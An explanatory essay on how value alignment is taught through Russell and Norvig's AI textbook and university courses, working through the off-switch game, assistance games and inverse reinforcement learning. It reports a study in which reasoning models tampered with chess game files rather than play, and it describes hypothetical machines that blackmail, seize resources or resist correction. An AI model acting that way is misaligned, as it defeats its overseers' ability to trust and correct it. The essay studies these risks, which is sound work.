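# Value alignment in standard AI textbooks and university AI safety courses

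## What value alignment means and how AI is taught in a computer science degree

Value alignment means making a machine's objectives agree with what the people it serves want. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had discussed the problem for years before 2020, when the fourth edition of the field's best-known textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, included it in the first chapter. Some universities now offer whole courses on it, but students have to choose them, and usually need to have heard of the subject first. Other computer science students are likely to encounter value alignment at university only in their degree's general AI teaching.

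### The terms

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence*, explain value alignment with a self-driving car. The car should reach its destination safely, but every road carries some risk of injury, so a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for how much progress, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a case from San Francisco, where the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh often got stuck behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car correctly followed its programmers' instruction to avoid contact with moving objects, but they had left out that some moving objects don't matter.

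The *standard model* is Russell and Norvig's name for the usual way of building AI systems: a person writes down a fixed, complete objective and the machine optimises it. Russell writes in *If We Succeed* (2022) that the field has worked within this model since it began. In a route planner, for example, the programmer supplies a map, a travel time for each road and a destination, and the program searches for the fastest route. The method works well here because the task comes with its objective built in. Driving a car has no such built-in objective, and a designer who tried to write a complete one would have to include the passenger's comfort and the patience of everyone else on the road.

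*AI safety* is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes harm from misaligned objectives, but also other kinds of harm. For example, a chemistry assistant that gives correct instructions to a poisoner does what its user wants, but a safety researcher would still count that as a failure.

*AI ethics* covers the moral and social questions that AI raises, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, Pisan (2026) describes how his students at the University of Washington Bothell debated whether a professor may use AI to grade their work and backed a right of appeal to a human. A class can spend an hour on that question without anyone mentioning a misspecified objective, so a week on ethics in a syllabus doesn't mean the students heard about value alignment.

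Developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, to train the language models behind chatbots. If a model writes two summaries of a news article about an election and only one says who won, a human rater picks that one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. This removes part of the difficulty with the standard model, because nobody has to write down what makes a good summary. But the reward model only approximates what people want. If raters prefer confident answers, the training will favour them even when they are wrong. An instructor can also teach RLHF purely as engineering, so its appearance on a syllabus is rather weak evidence that students met the argument about objectives.

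### The textbook and Russell's two roles

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Norvig was a director of research at Google when the fourth edition came out. They published their textbook in 1995 and revised it in 2003, 2009 and 2020. The book is organised around the intelligent agent, which is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Russell and Norvig use this idea to connect subjects that developed separately, such as logic, planning, robotics and machine learning.

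In the preface to the 2003 edition, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, Russell and Norvig wrote that the book was mainly for an undergraduate course or sequence of courses. Readers needed only a second-year knowledge of basic algorithms, data structures and complexity. Graduate students could also use it, perhaps with some research papers added. The edition had 27 chapters, each meant to take about a week of lectures, so the whole book would fill two semesters. Russell and Norvig expected instructors with only one semester to choose which parts to teach.

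More than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first edition by then. Pearson, the publisher, now advertises the digital version of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) as "the definitive AI textbook" and says more than 1,500 universities have adopted the book. These claims come from the seller, and a university can count as an adopter regardless of which parts of the book its students read.

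Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* gained a section on the ethical implications of AI in the closing part of its 2003 edition. Section 26.3 of the 2009 edition contained what *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper on teaching the subject, calls a brief overview of ethics and risks. The paper also mentions a small number of separate courses on AI ethics, including one at the University of Kentucky that taught computer ethics through science fiction. In the fourth edition of the textbook, Russell and Norvig (2020) moved the material on objectives to the front and generalised their definition of an AI system so that the machine may be uncertain what the people it works for really want.

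The change partly reflects Russell's work outside the textbook. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which researches machines of this kind, and in October 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers that argues for abandoning the standard model. His reason, he said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, was that systems with the wrong objective "could have arbitrarily bad consequences". The textbook's fourth edition followed about six months later. Anca Dragan, who helped lead the Center at its founding, is a contributing writer to Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*.

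The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already brought the worry to many readers in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a badly chosen goal without anyone being able to correct it. Russell and Norvig cite his book as one reason such concerns spread.

Russell therefore wrote about value alignment both as co-author of the standard textbook and as the leader of a research programme. This gave the subject a route into classrooms that few other research programmes could have had. It also means that the first chapter of the fourth edition argues for a position rather than reporting what the field had agreed on by 2020. Russell and Norvig concede in it that almost all AI research to date, and almost all the technical material in their book, belongs to the standard model. An instructor who finds the argument unconvincing, or who wants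 to get to search algorithms by the second week, can skip it and still teach most of the rest.

### Where a student meets AI

A computer science degree usually begins with programming, data structures and some mathematics. Students then take a required core, which typically includes algorithms and computer systems, followed by electives. AI tends to come late. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) places the typical AI course in the third or fourth year, after data structures. *Comparing Artificial Intelligence Curricula in Canadian and US Universities* (Zhang) reports that students in both countries can usually take data science courses earlier than AI or machine learning courses, which may have a range of prerequisites.

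Russell and Norvig's book best fits the *introductory AI course*, which surveys methods for getting a machine to decide what to do, such as search, logic, planning and reasoning under uncertainty. A *machine learning course* is narrower and covers methods that use data to improve a program's predictions or choices. *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (2023) reprints two course descriptions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that show how little the two courses may overlap. The machine learning course covers over-fitting, classification and neural networks, while the AI course covers constraint satisfaction, logical inference and planning. Many of the students who go on to build AI systems will want the machine learning course, and a student who takes only that course could easily graduate without opening Russell and Norvig.

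Beyond these, students can take electives in particular areas, such as computer vision or language processing, and at some universities a course on AI ethics or AI safety. Graduate seminars, where a small group reads research papers together, are mostly for master's and doctoral students. Electives and seminars are generally optional, so the introductory AI course is the only one that might reach every student, and whether it does depends on the university.

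San Diego State University's *CS Undergraduate Curriculum Fall 2021* (2021) required every computer science major to take Introduction to Artificial Intelligence. Bowdoin College's *Computer Science* requires one course from an AI group, but students can choose Financial Machine Learning or Deep Learning for Computer Vision instead of the general course. Carleton College's *Major Requirements* includes no AI course in the required core, and none of the nine required courses at NYU Abu Dhabi is an AI course. The University of New Mexico's *BS Core Requirements* lists AI as one of the fields in which students may specialise through technical electives. Lafayette College's recently revised core, set out in *The Degree Requirements (Apply to the class of 2030 and later)*, still has no AI course, though it includes one called Computers & Society.

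Six degrees are too few to give a rate, and the largest recent survey doesn't give one either. In spring 2026, Muzny and colleagues collected data on 569 American institutions, which together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. They found that 249 of the institutions offered at least one major, minor, concentration or certificate with AI in the title. They left the AI courses inside ordinary computer science degrees to later research, but they do say that many universities without an AI programme offer AI topics as electives.

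The subject might also come up in a required ethics course. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, a review of 250 computer science degrees around the world, found that only 33% of the universities require a computing ethics course and almost half offer none.

### From the page to the student

For a textbook to teach a student an idea, the book must contain it, an instructor must list the book and assign the relevant passage, and the student must take the course and remember the idea. Each condition needs its own kind of evidence, but people who write about AI education often have evidence for one and assume the others.

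Anyone can find out what the book contains by reading it, provided they check the edition, since a course may still use the 2009 edition, which has a different first chapter. The evidence for which courses list the book comes from adoption lists, syllabi and publishers' figures.

It is much harder to find out whether an instructor assigned the passage. The best evidence is a reading schedule that gives section numbers. *Book chapters and video lectures*, a public course page, lists sections 19.1 to 19.9 of Russell and Norvig, on learning from examples, and separately lists video lectures on algorithmic bias and on reasons to fear AI. Most syllabi are less exact, and even an exact one records only what the instructor planned to teach. Pisan is unusually frank about this. He listed Russell and Norvig on his syllabus for introductory AI in both 2023 and 2026, but taught both classes from programming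 projects, in-class exercises and his own materials instead of the book. His 2026 syllabus also set aside weeks five to eight for building a language model from scratch, but time ran short, the class spent those hours on team projects, and only an optional reading was left.

Degree rules and enrolment figures help show whether students take the course. A rule requiring it is nearly enough evidence, but for an elective, the only adequate evidence is the number of students who take it as a share of those in the degree. Finding out whether students remember the material requires evidence from the students themselves, ideally from a test or an interview some time after the course, because an exam in the final week mostly measures revision. Course evaluations are easier to get, but they record whether students liked the teaching rather than what they remember.

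All of these conditions must hold for a student to learn the idea from the book, so the proportions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all computer science students study where the AI instructor lists the fourth edition, half of those have an instructor who assigns the passage on value alignment, half of those take the course, and half of those remember the idea a year later. One student in sixteen would then have learned the idea from the book and remembered it. Adoption is the easiest of these conditions to count, but it only sets an upper limit on how many students the book could have reached.

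Students can also encounter value alignment without reading about it in Russell and Norvig. Pisan opened his 2026 course, which had forty-six students, with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player acts as a machine whose sole aim is to make paperclips. The students then wrote two or three pages about the game, and one of the prompts was to connect it to the value alignment problem. Pisan makes no claim about what they learned, but they encountered the idea in the first week of an ordinary introductory course. A search for assigned pages of Russell and Norvig would not have found this example.

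## What the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig says about value alignment

In every edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig have discussed what might happen if AI research succeeded. They ended the first edition (1995) with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that it pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. The third edition (2009) had a good deal about the dangers, much of it a survey of other people's writing. In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig themselves argue that the field's usual way of designing machines is probably wrong in the long run, and they begin this argument within the first few pages.

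### The third edition

The 2009 edition covered the subject briefly in its first chapter. Page 12 mentioned the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves might quickly surpass human intelligence. Page 27 had a sentence on "Friendly AI", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for machines designed not to harm people. The main treatment came in section 26.3, in the second-to-last chapter. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a forum post from 2011, goes through that section. Russell and Norvig listed six risks. They gave a paragraph or two to each of the first five, such as job losses and a loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

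Those pages describe three ways for a machine to go wrong. It may misjudge the state of the world, like a missile defence system that wrongly detects an attack and fires back. It may have the wrong utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. For example, a machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, on the reasoning that people will always find a way to suffer. Or the machine's learning may turn it into something its designers didn't intend. Russell and Norvig called this the most serious possibility and covered it in the most depth.

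From there they mostly reported other writers' views. I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would design still better ones. Yudkowsky wanted friendliness designed in from the start. Steve Omohundro thought that even a chess program could endanger society, and Marvin Minsky had suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to make more computers. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, welcomed the section as mainstream exposure for its work in a forum post titled *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*. Reporting others' views left some doubt about what Russell and Norvig themselves believed. They presented Yudkowsky's problem as one of putting AI systems under checks and balances, and a commenter on the post couldn't tell whether they had misread him or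 were quietly disagreeing.

In the 2009 edition, Russell and Norvig also wrote in their own voice that specifying the right utility function is "not so easy". While discussing Yudkowsky, they wrote that a program can't simply have a static utility function, because circumstances change and so does what people want. For example, a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. This is much of the premise of the 2020 argument, but the 2009 edition presented it as one of three hazards, after twenty-five chapters of methods.

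### Russell's call in 2014

According to Russell, the people who worried about superhuman AI when the third edition came out were mostly outside mainstream research. By 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream, and in 2014 he made the case in a reply on the website Edge. He was responding to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the fear of AI taking over a religious idea expressed in technical terms. Lanier imagined cheap drones that kill people, sent out by either terrorists or an AI system. He argued that because the deaths are the same in both cases, society should worry about the drones, and that talk of AI is a distraction. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, whose founding director was Nick Bostrom, has reproduced the main passages of Russell's reply.

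Russell replied that the concern was about machines that make very good decisions, not machines that become conscious. "Good" here means scoring well on a utility function written by a person, and that function may not match human values. A sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both are useful for almost any task.

He added that when a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Suppose a delivery van's objective counts only time and fuel. If driving a little more noisily saves a second, the van will do it, and it will keep getting louder to save more seconds until it is as loud as it can get. The example depends on noise being linked to speed, since changing a variable that has no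 effect on time or fuel would not help the van meet its objective. On a real road, however, most things people care about are linked to how a van drives.

Russell concluded that the field should change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Alignment would then be an intrinsic part of AI, much as containment is of nuclear fusion research. He also argued that even fairly unintelligent systems will need value alignment if they operate among people. This second claim is probably more useful in a textbook, because a student who finds superintelligence far-fetched can still see why a household robot has to know what the household wants.

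At this stage Russell still talked mostly about getting the right values into the machine. "I think we will have to build in these value functions," he said in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), where he described a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. He expected machines to learn much of what they needed by watching people, through inverse reinforcement learning. In an essay for Edge he came closer to the position of the fourth edition. He suggested that designers could give a machine a very broad range of starting guesses about what humans value and make it averse to risk. It would then talk to people at length, and read their literature and history, before it did anything serious.

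*AI and Uncertainty* traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when Russell was on the Paris Metro listening to a choral piece he was about to rehearse. It occurred to him that machines should work with people on their changing goals instead of being given an objective and pursuing it on their own. If that account is right, the 2015 interview suggests that he took a while to give up the older way of talking.

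### The argument in the first chapter

Pearson, in its list of changes to *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the definition of an AI system "generalized" because it now allows for uncertainty about human objectives. The new definition is a generalization in the mathematical sense, since it includes the old one as a special case. A machine in the standard model has one utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score. Under the new definition, it can have many candidate functions, each with a probability, and weigh its actions against all of them. A fixed objective is the case in which one candidate has a probability of 1, so Russell and Norvig could change the definition and keep the chapters they had written under the old one.

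Russell and Norvig give their reasons in section 1.1.5 of *Artificial Intelligence*, "Beneficial machines". They say the standard model suits chess but not self-driving. In a laboratory or a simulator, a wrong objective is easy to correct by resetting the system, fixing the objective and trying again. Once a system is out in the world, the mistake has consequences before anyone can fix it, and Russell and Norvig add that these get worse as the system gets more intelligent.

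Russell and Norvig then return to chess, which they used a page earlier as an example of a task with no such problem. A machine that can reason and act beyond the board might hypnotise or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or seize extra computing power. They say this behaviour would follow logically from making victory the machine's only objective, and would not be insane or unintelligent.

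The machine has the same objective in both versions of the example, but it can do more in one than in the other. Russell had made a similar point to Quanta Magazine when he said that a program that learned to play Atari games couldn't tamper with the mechanism that displayed its score, because it could act only inside the game and had no robot arm. So nobody can judge an objective to be safe by reading it, because one that works well in a closed program may stop working when someone connects the program to the internet.

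The chess machine was imaginary in 2020, but *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) reports that some reasoning models, when told to beat a strong chess engine, often tampered with the game's files instead of outplaying it. Other language models, such as GPT-4o, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

In section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", Russell and Norvig discuss machines more capable than people. They mention Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whose views they had described at length in 2009, only by name, in brackets. They trace the worry about such machines back to Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and before him to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

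Russell and Norvig call the general unease about superintelligence the *gorilla problem*. About seven million years ago, one primate species split into two lines, one leading to gorillas and the other to humans, and today gorillas have essentially no control over their future. If humans would stand in the same relation to superhuman AI, perhaps researchers should stop working on it and give up the benefits. They answer that people design AI systems, so a loss of control would result from a design failure, and researchers should find out where the design could fail.

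This reasoning is hopeful but rather hasty. Gorillas had no say in the design of humans, but a failure can be the designer's fault and still be very hard to avoid. Developers also train modern systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so "we design them" is less reassuring than it would be for a bridge. In 2009, Russell and Norvig ranked learning that goes astray as the greatest danger, and their 2020 answer is least reassuring about that danger.

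To explain the source of the failure, Russell and Norvig cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, after Arthur Samuel's checkers program had learned to beat its creator, Wiener warned about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they are running. He wrote that with such a machine "we had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into it is the one we really desire. Russell and Norvig call this the *King Midas problem*. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. In stories of this kind, the third wish, if there is one, is to undo the first two, but Wiener was worried about machines that people could not correct in this way.

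Russell and Norvig take Wiener's warning as a reason to avoid putting a definite purpose into the machine, rather than as advice to write objectives more carefully. They want the machine to try to achieve human objectives while knowing that it is uncertain what they are. This uncertainty should give it reasons to act cautiously, ask permission, learn from watching people and defer to them.

### Does uncertainty follow from the difficulty of specifying objectives?

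The premise is hard to dispute, since anyone who has tried to write down what counts as good driving will accept that the list is probably incomplete. It most directly supports a fairly modest conclusion, that a machine shouldn't be more certain of its objective than the people who wrote it. If the designers suspect that they have left something out, a machine that treats their list as complete is working from a false belief. Such a machine also has no reason to learn from complaints. When a passenger shouts at the car to slow down, only a car that is uncertain of its objective can treat this as evidence about what it should aim for. This is the best part of Russell and Norvig's proposal, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

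Uncertainty about what a person wants does not always make a robot cautious. Suppose a household robot is 90% sure its owner wants some old boxes thrown away, which would be worth 10 points to the owner, but sees a 10% chance that they hold keepsakes, whose loss would be worth −50. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the robot asks first, it will throw the boxes out only when the owner wants that, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus a penalty for the interruption. If the penalty is 1 point, the robot should ask. If the owner is asleep or abroad and the penalty is 6, the robot should go ahead and risk the keepsakes. The robot is equally uncertain in both cases, but it asks only when the penalty is small enough, and asking helps only if the owner gives a useful answer. Russell's earlier essay for Edge had listed risk aversion as an ingredient separate from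 broad uncertainty, and the example suggests why he might have wanted both.

Designers no longer have to write the objective, but they still have to specify which objectives the machine will consider and what it should infer from people's behaviour. If what the owner wants isn't among those objectives, the machine can watch for years without finding it. A broader set makes that less likely, but the machine then has to ask more questions and learns more slowly. The machine also still has one fixed instruction, to satisfy these people's preferences, and somebody has to get that right.

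Russell and Norvig end their argument in *Artificial Intelligence* by naming two difficulties. First, people's choices reflect their preferences only through a very complicated mind, so it is hard to infer the preferences from the choices. Second, people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group, in which case it isn't clear what the machine should do.

Critics often raise the second difficulty by asking whose values the machine would get. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies that nobody he knows in alignment research believes in a single universal set of values to put into machines. He says the most common misunderstanding of his work is that he wants to install his own ideal value system. His reply answers the charge of imposing one morality on everyone, but doesn't settle what a robot should do when one parent wants the heating on and the other wants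 it off.

A designer can also respond to the premise by keeping the machine's range of action small, as with a chess program that can only move pieces, or by correcting the objective after release, as companies do with most of their software. Russell and Norvig reject the reset-and-retry approach for systems deployed in the real world. This is too strong for a spam filter or a route planner, since an engineer can notice the error and send out a correction the next day. Their position is stronger where a mistake does irreversible harm before anyone notices it, or where the machine is capable enough to resist correction. The latter was the second problem in Russell's 2014 comment. How far a reader should give up the standard model therefore depends a good deal on how capable that reader expects machines to become, and an instructor can accept everything Russell and Norvig say about the self-driving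 car and still disagree with them about that.

### How much of the book is about it

Five sections of the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, the version sold outside the United States, hold most of the material on value alignment. The lengths in the table are rough counts based on the contents list. Each page range runs from the start of the section to the next heading, and the length is the difference between the two page numbers.

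| Section | Number in the US edition | Number in the Global Edition | Global Edition pages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and Benefits of AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 49–52 | 3 |
| Unknown Preferences | 16.7 | 15.7 | 543–547 | 4 |
| Apprenticeship and Inverse Reinforcement Learning | 22.6 | 23.6 | 863–866 | 3 |
| Humans and Robots | 26.8 | 26.8 | 968–975 | 7 |
| The Ethics of AI | 27.3 | 28.3 | 1037–1056 | 19 |

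The five sections total 36 pages, or about 3.4% of the book's 1,055 pages of chapters (pages 19 to 1073).

More than half of the 36 pages belong to the section on ethics, much of which is about other topics. Pearson's description of the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence* mentions new material on privacy, fairness and the future of work alongside safe AI. Without the ethics section, the total falls to 17 pages, or 1.6% of the book. But the count leaves out section 1.1.5, where Russell and Norvig first state the problem, because it is only a small part of section 1.1. It also omits assistance games, which are in the chapter on decisions involving several agents and have no heading in the table of contents. A fair estimate is between 2% and 4% of the book.

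That is still a large change from 2009, when the book covered the extinction risk in three and a half pages near the back. Students now meet the value alignment problem in the opening section, and again in the chapters on decisions, reinforcement learning and robotics if their course covers them.

Russell and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that the standard model dominates the field, and therefore almost all of their technical material. The exceptions are what they describe as some early results: a proof about when a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, the analysis of assistance games, and the methods of inverse reinforcement learning. A student who works through the book in order reads in the first chapter that fixed objectives are probably a mistake, then spends most of the next thousand pages learning how to optimise them. Russell and Norvig could hardly have done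 otherwise in 2020, since they could only teach methods that researchers had developed.

Anyone looking for these passages in a syllabus has to know which version of the book the course uses. The Global Edition moves the chapter on probabilistic programming from 15 to 18 and adds "Knowledge in Learning" as chapter 20, which changes many of the chapter and section numbers. For example, section 22.6 covers inverse reinforcement learning in the US edition but recurrent neural networks in the Global Edition.

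The fourth edition is still the current one. Pearson listed the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence* as the fourth in May 2026, and its American page still showed the fourth edition in July 2026. The Global Edition's listed publication date, July 2024, is for a relisting of the same edition. Neither listing supports a blog's claim of a "2026 revision". Students who buy the book new are therefore reading an argument that Russell and Norvig published in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

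## The mathematics of uncertain objectives that the book teaches

In their first chapter, Russell and Norvig promise a proof that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to let people switch it off. They give it in section 16.7 of the US edition, using the example of a robot, Robbie, who works for a busy woman, Harriet. Robbie can book her an expensive hotel room or ask her first. The proof is a few lines long and uses only expected values.

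### The deference result

Let *u* be what the booking is worth to Harriet. It is positive if she would be glad of the room and negative if she would object. Robbie's aim is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know *u* and has only a probability density *P*(*u*) over the possible values. If Robbie books without asking, the expected value is the mean of *u*, which Russell and Norvig split into two parts at zero:

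$$EU(\text{act})=\int_{-\infty}^{0}u\,P(u)\,du+\int_{0}^{\infty}u\,P(u)\,du$$

If Robbie asks, Harriet agrees when *u* is positive and the booking goes ahead. When *u* is negative she refuses, and a refusal is worth 0. The first integral therefore drops out:

$$EU(\text{defer})=0+\int_{0}^{\infty}u\,P(u)\,du$$

Deferring is worth at least as much as acting, because the missing integral adds up only losses. The difference in value is the size of that integral, and it is zero only if Robbie is certain that Harriet doesn't object.

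In *Human Compatible*, Russell makes *u* equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60, and Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The mean is 10, so booking outright is worth 10. There is a 60% chance that *u* is positive, and its average value is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because Robbie avoids a 40% chance of making a booking worth −20 to Harriet on average.

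The result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a research paper that Russell co-wrote. In the paper, the robot can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. This option makes no difference to the hotel example, since booking is already better than doing nothing. But if *u* ranged from −60 to 40, the mean would be −10, and a robot that couldn't ask should do nothing. Asking would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it would still be the best option. The general theorem is that deferring is better than both acting and switching off whenever the robot gives some probability to Harriet wanting the action and some to her not wanting it.

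Asking helps only because Harriet's answer depends on what she wants. If she tossed a coin, asking would be worth 5 instead of 10, so Robbie should just book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random switch-off to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about its plan. But when a sensible person reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that the plan was bad. They note that this reasoning matches an older theorem in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

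### When asking costs something or Harriet makes mistakes

Asking usually has some downside. If the interruption lowers Harriet's payoff by *c* points, deferring is worth 18 − *c*, so Robbie should ask only if *c* is below 8.

Harriet may also choose wrongly. Let *e* be the chance that she does, whether the booking is good or bad. Good bookings then go ahead with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 18(1 − *e*), and bad ones with probability *e*, which contributes −8*e*. Deferring is worth 18 − 26*e* in total, so Robbie should ask her rather than act alone unless *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31.

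That margin is large only because Robbie knows so little about what Harriet wants. Neth also considers a robot that is 90% sure Harriet wants the room, with *u* ranging from −10 to 90. Booking is then worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Harriet never errs. With the same chance of error as before, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, which is less than booking once *e* passes about 0.012. This more confident Robbie should therefore book without asking if Harriet errs more often than about once in eighty decisions. Neth points out that the error could also come from a noisy line that turns her "no" into a "yes".

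In some cases a machine is plainly right to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car's decisions are more reliable than the toddler's, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

A fixed error rate is rather crude, because it makes Harriet as likely to approve a disastrous booking as a slightly bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that she slips mostly when little is at stake. In their model she lets the robot go ahead with probability

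$$\pi(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/\beta}}$$

where β measures how careless she is. With β at 10, she would approve a booking worth −5 about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2% of the time. If the robot's belief about *u* also follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of agreeing rises with *u*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is unsure and the human's answers track her interests. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *The Off-Switch Game* thus treats deference as a trade-off between the robot's ignorance of what she wants and her ignorance of what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game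 for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Greater doubt gives Robbie more reason to ask, but too much makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this for a robot that gets a noisy reading of what each customer wants. The robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. With more uncertainty than that, its incentive to defer kept rising while its value to customers fell, and its value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for general-purpose assistants, which can do many things.

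### Assistance games

Unlike the hotel story, which allows one question and one answer, an assistance game can run for many moves. Russell and Norvig cover these games in chapter 18. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a quantity that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, although the rules specify neither behavior.

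In their own small example, Harriet and Robbie (the textbook's names for the players) make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, Robbie treats every value of θ as equally likely.

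Suppose θ is 0.49, so that Harriet very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. If Robbie expects this, it learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead made one of each, and Robbie took this to mean that she was nearly indifferent, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Harriet would lose 0.02 on her own turn but gain 4.1 on Robbie's.

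Solving the game means finding the value of θ at which Harriet is indifferent between making two staples and making one of each item. If she makes two staples, Robbie makes 90 more, and the total is worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 1 + 50 = 51. These are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she is indifferent between one of each and two paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Harriet should make two staples when θ is below 0.446, one of each when it is between the two values, and two paperclips when it is above 0.554.

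Robbie's replies must also be best responses to Harriet's choices. After Harriet makes one of each, Robbie's average estimate of θ is 0.5, so making 50 of each has an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for making 90 of either item. After she makes two staples, its estimate is about 0.22, and making 90 staples is clearly best. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, with the same boundaries that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but Harriet does so across a tenth of the range because her choice gives Robbie information about θ.

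The solution assumes that Harriet and Robbie interpret the moves in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both players, since one is a person. A real Harriet with θ at 0.49 might make two staples because she slightly prefers them, and Robbie would misjudge how strong that preference is.

Computation is a further obstacle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a game of this kind reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see part of the situation. Robbie then needs to track only its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history of play. Such problems are still hard to solve beyond toy sizes. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the work by an exponential factor. Their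 method also works without assuming the human is rational.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

When Robbie works out θ from what Harriet makes, it is doing a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the machine finds behaviour that scores well on it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts from a record of a person's behaviour and infers the reward function the person was pursuing.

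Copying that function into the robot would be a mistake. Someone who watches people in the morning will conclude that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself rather than for the person. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to satisfy the human's preferences.

A harder problem is that the standard method assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were watching. Robots often learn poorly from efficient behaviour. For example, a person who makes one cup of coffee never shows the robot where the spare beans are. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert demonstration, which went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, with an instructive one that visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions per condition, robots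 that saw instructive demonstrations inferred the rewards better and then acted better on them.

Even a complete record of someone's perfect choices isn't enough to determine what they want. A reward function that gives every outcome the same score makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record. Researchers rule out such reward functions with extra assumptions, but the main difficulty is that people also choose imperfectly.

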